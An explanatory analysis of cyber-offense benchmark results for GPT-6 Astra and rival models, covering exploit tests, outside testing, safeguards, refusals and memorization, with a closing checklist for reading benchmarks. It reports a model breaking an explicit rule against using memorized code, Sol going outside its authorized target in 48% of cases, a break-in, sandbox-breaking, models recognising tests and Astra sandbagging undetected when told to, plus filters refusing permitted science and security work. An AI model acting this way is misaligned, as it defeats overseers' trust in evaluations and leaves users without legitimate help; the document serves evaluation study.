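Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A perfect score has no finite log-odds, and shows only that Astra's ability is above the range the test can measure.

OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected such results, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so the model can't have learned about these flaws in training. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on this second test.

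Memory does not necessarily account for the other 61 points. The new test requires the model to run its own code in official Chrome releases as well as in V8, and OpenAI says that some of the flaws may not allow this. For example, if only 12 of the 20 can be exploited, 39.0% would be about two-thirds of the possible score. The test does show that Astra can exploit flaws it has never seen, and it separates strong models from one another, which the original test no longer does.

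### What outside testers found

Irregular ran both models on FrontierCyber, where the target is real, current software or hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.35 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.89 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.14 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | None |

The difficulty labels below Elite are not very reliable, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Across all 226 challenges, the gain in log-odds is 1.24. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, Astra's success rate rose from 27% to 59%, a gain of 1.36 in log-odds.

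Not every hacking skill improved much. In Irregular's short, well-defined tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51% at evasion, a skill that someone attacking a monitored network would badly need.

Irregular is an outside tester, but it carried out this work with OpenAI, so the testing is not fully independent. OpenAI says experts found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in hardened browsers and operating systems, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one of Irregular's cases, Astra ran its own code in a common browser, but only with the browser's content sandbox switched off. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have given the model more help.

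AISI's results are the most independent. Its newest range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger security than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra completed all 11 runs that weren't cut short and that Sol never completed one. A model with a true success rate below 76% would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 11. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

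These outside results support the pattern in OpenAI's table. Artificial Analysis measured gains on everyday tasks ranging from −0.19 on DeepSWE to 0.77 on Terminal-Bench, while gains on Irregular's two broadest hacking tests were above 1.2.

### The model and the product

OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as Critical, the higher of its two thresholds. The rating applies to the model when it has the right tools and doesn't have the public product's restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that company policy therefore required safeguards even for internal use, including encrypted copies of the model and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop its work.

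The version of Astra in ChatGPT reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create even a proof-of-concept exploit for a flaw. OpenAI's 42.4% on ExploitGym comes from a version without those safeguards, while the scores on everyday tasks roughly describe what the public can use. For an ordinary user, Astra is therefore far better at office work than at hacking.

The competitors' columns require equally careful reading. Anthropic offers the same model under two names, Fable with strict safeguards and Mythos with fewer. In the ExploitGym row, the 30.4% that OpenAI lists for Fable 5.1 comes from Mythos, according to a footnote.

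Safeguards can also distort scores on ordinary tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA's science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%, and its rank from second to 94th, when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of passing the questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Its score across the whole test suite hardly changed. The GPQA score fell because the model's filters treat much of biology and chemistry as risky, not because the model had become worse at science.

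In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted security customers. Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so refusals alone don't explain the difference between them.

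If the test settings were the same, which is uncertain, the specialised version added about 2 points to Sol's score and 6 to Astra's. Astra scored 12 points higher than Sol, so most of the growth on this test came with the new general model. OpenAI may have trained Astra itself on cyber tasks, so that growth is not necessarily a by-product of general training.

### Answers from memory

A model can find a flaw in a program by analyzing the code or by comparing it with an original memorized in training. Irregular examined this in October 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The testers had inserted flaws into open-source programs, whose original code is widely available and probably in the training data.

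Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that code reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. In some of those runs the remembered code provided an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the successes were false. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the model. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

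The 80% figure comes from GLM-5.3 on one kind of test and can't be applied to Astra. It is still a reason to trust Astra's results on recent flaws and FrontierCyber more than its perfect score on ExploitBench. Everyday tests that use public code or published exam questions have the same weakness, so memorization could inflate gains on both everyday and risky tasks.

### Cheating, and knowing it is a test

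Remembering code broke no rules in that test. In a later test, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers, and a tester who checks only the answers would give them full marks.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of this kind to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible hacking task goes outside its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. If any of Sol's other scores include successes that came from breaking the rules, Astra's real improvement is larger than the table suggests. But such cheating can also require skill, as the break-in did.

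Zero cases in one test is also limited evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI later added a note to the system card saying that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform without being detected. There is no sign that it did so unprompted, but the finding makes a low score on a dangerous skill slightly weaker evidence that the model lacks that skill.

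### What the newer releases change

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version of the programming test, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. Astra scored 42.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%. On CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic's test of a model's ability to find 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%.

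In log-odds, Anthropic's new model gained 0.70 in programming and 0.87 in finding security flaws, so its hacking gain doesn't stand out as Astra's did. The flaws in that test were already public, so the model may have remembered some of them. According to a footnote mentioned in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), the model is roughly level with the older Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other cyber tests.

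The public product changed separately from the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and that Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. A test of the public version could therefore show better hacking results even if the model's skill had stayed the same, and some of the answers would come from Opus 4.8.

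OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and tightened its restrictions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on browser flaws from June to August, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI says stricter refusals make it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

In September, OpenAI had reported a score of 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra on what appears to be the same test. The gain is 0.92 if both scores come from the November release and 0.59 if the older score comes from September. OpenAI warns in its system cards that scores for earlier models can differ from those published when the models launched, so both scores should come from the same table.

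GPT-6.2 Astra's everyday gains were smaller. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports rises of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and 6.2 on a new version of GDPval, or about 0.2 to 0.3 in log-odds for scores near the middle of the scale. Biology again improved less than hacking, and thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores on some biology tests fell slightly.

OpenAI has also introduced LifeVal, a test of difficult everyday tasks outside work, which earlier releases had hardly measured. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on it.

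### A checklist for the next release

1. Sort the tests by what people would use the skill for, and note which domains have no test.
2. Take both models' scores from the same table, and convert them to log-odds unless one is close to 0% or 100%.
3. Compare the hacking gain with several measures of general progress, including programming.
4. Read the footnotes for the harness, effort, time limits and credit for unfinished work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) found that one headline comparison covered 122 tasks for OpenAI's model and 113 for Anthropic's.
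5. Find out whether the tested version had the public product's safeguards, and whether refusals counted as failures.
6. Give more weight to tasks newer than the model's training data, and to testers who read how it reached its answers.
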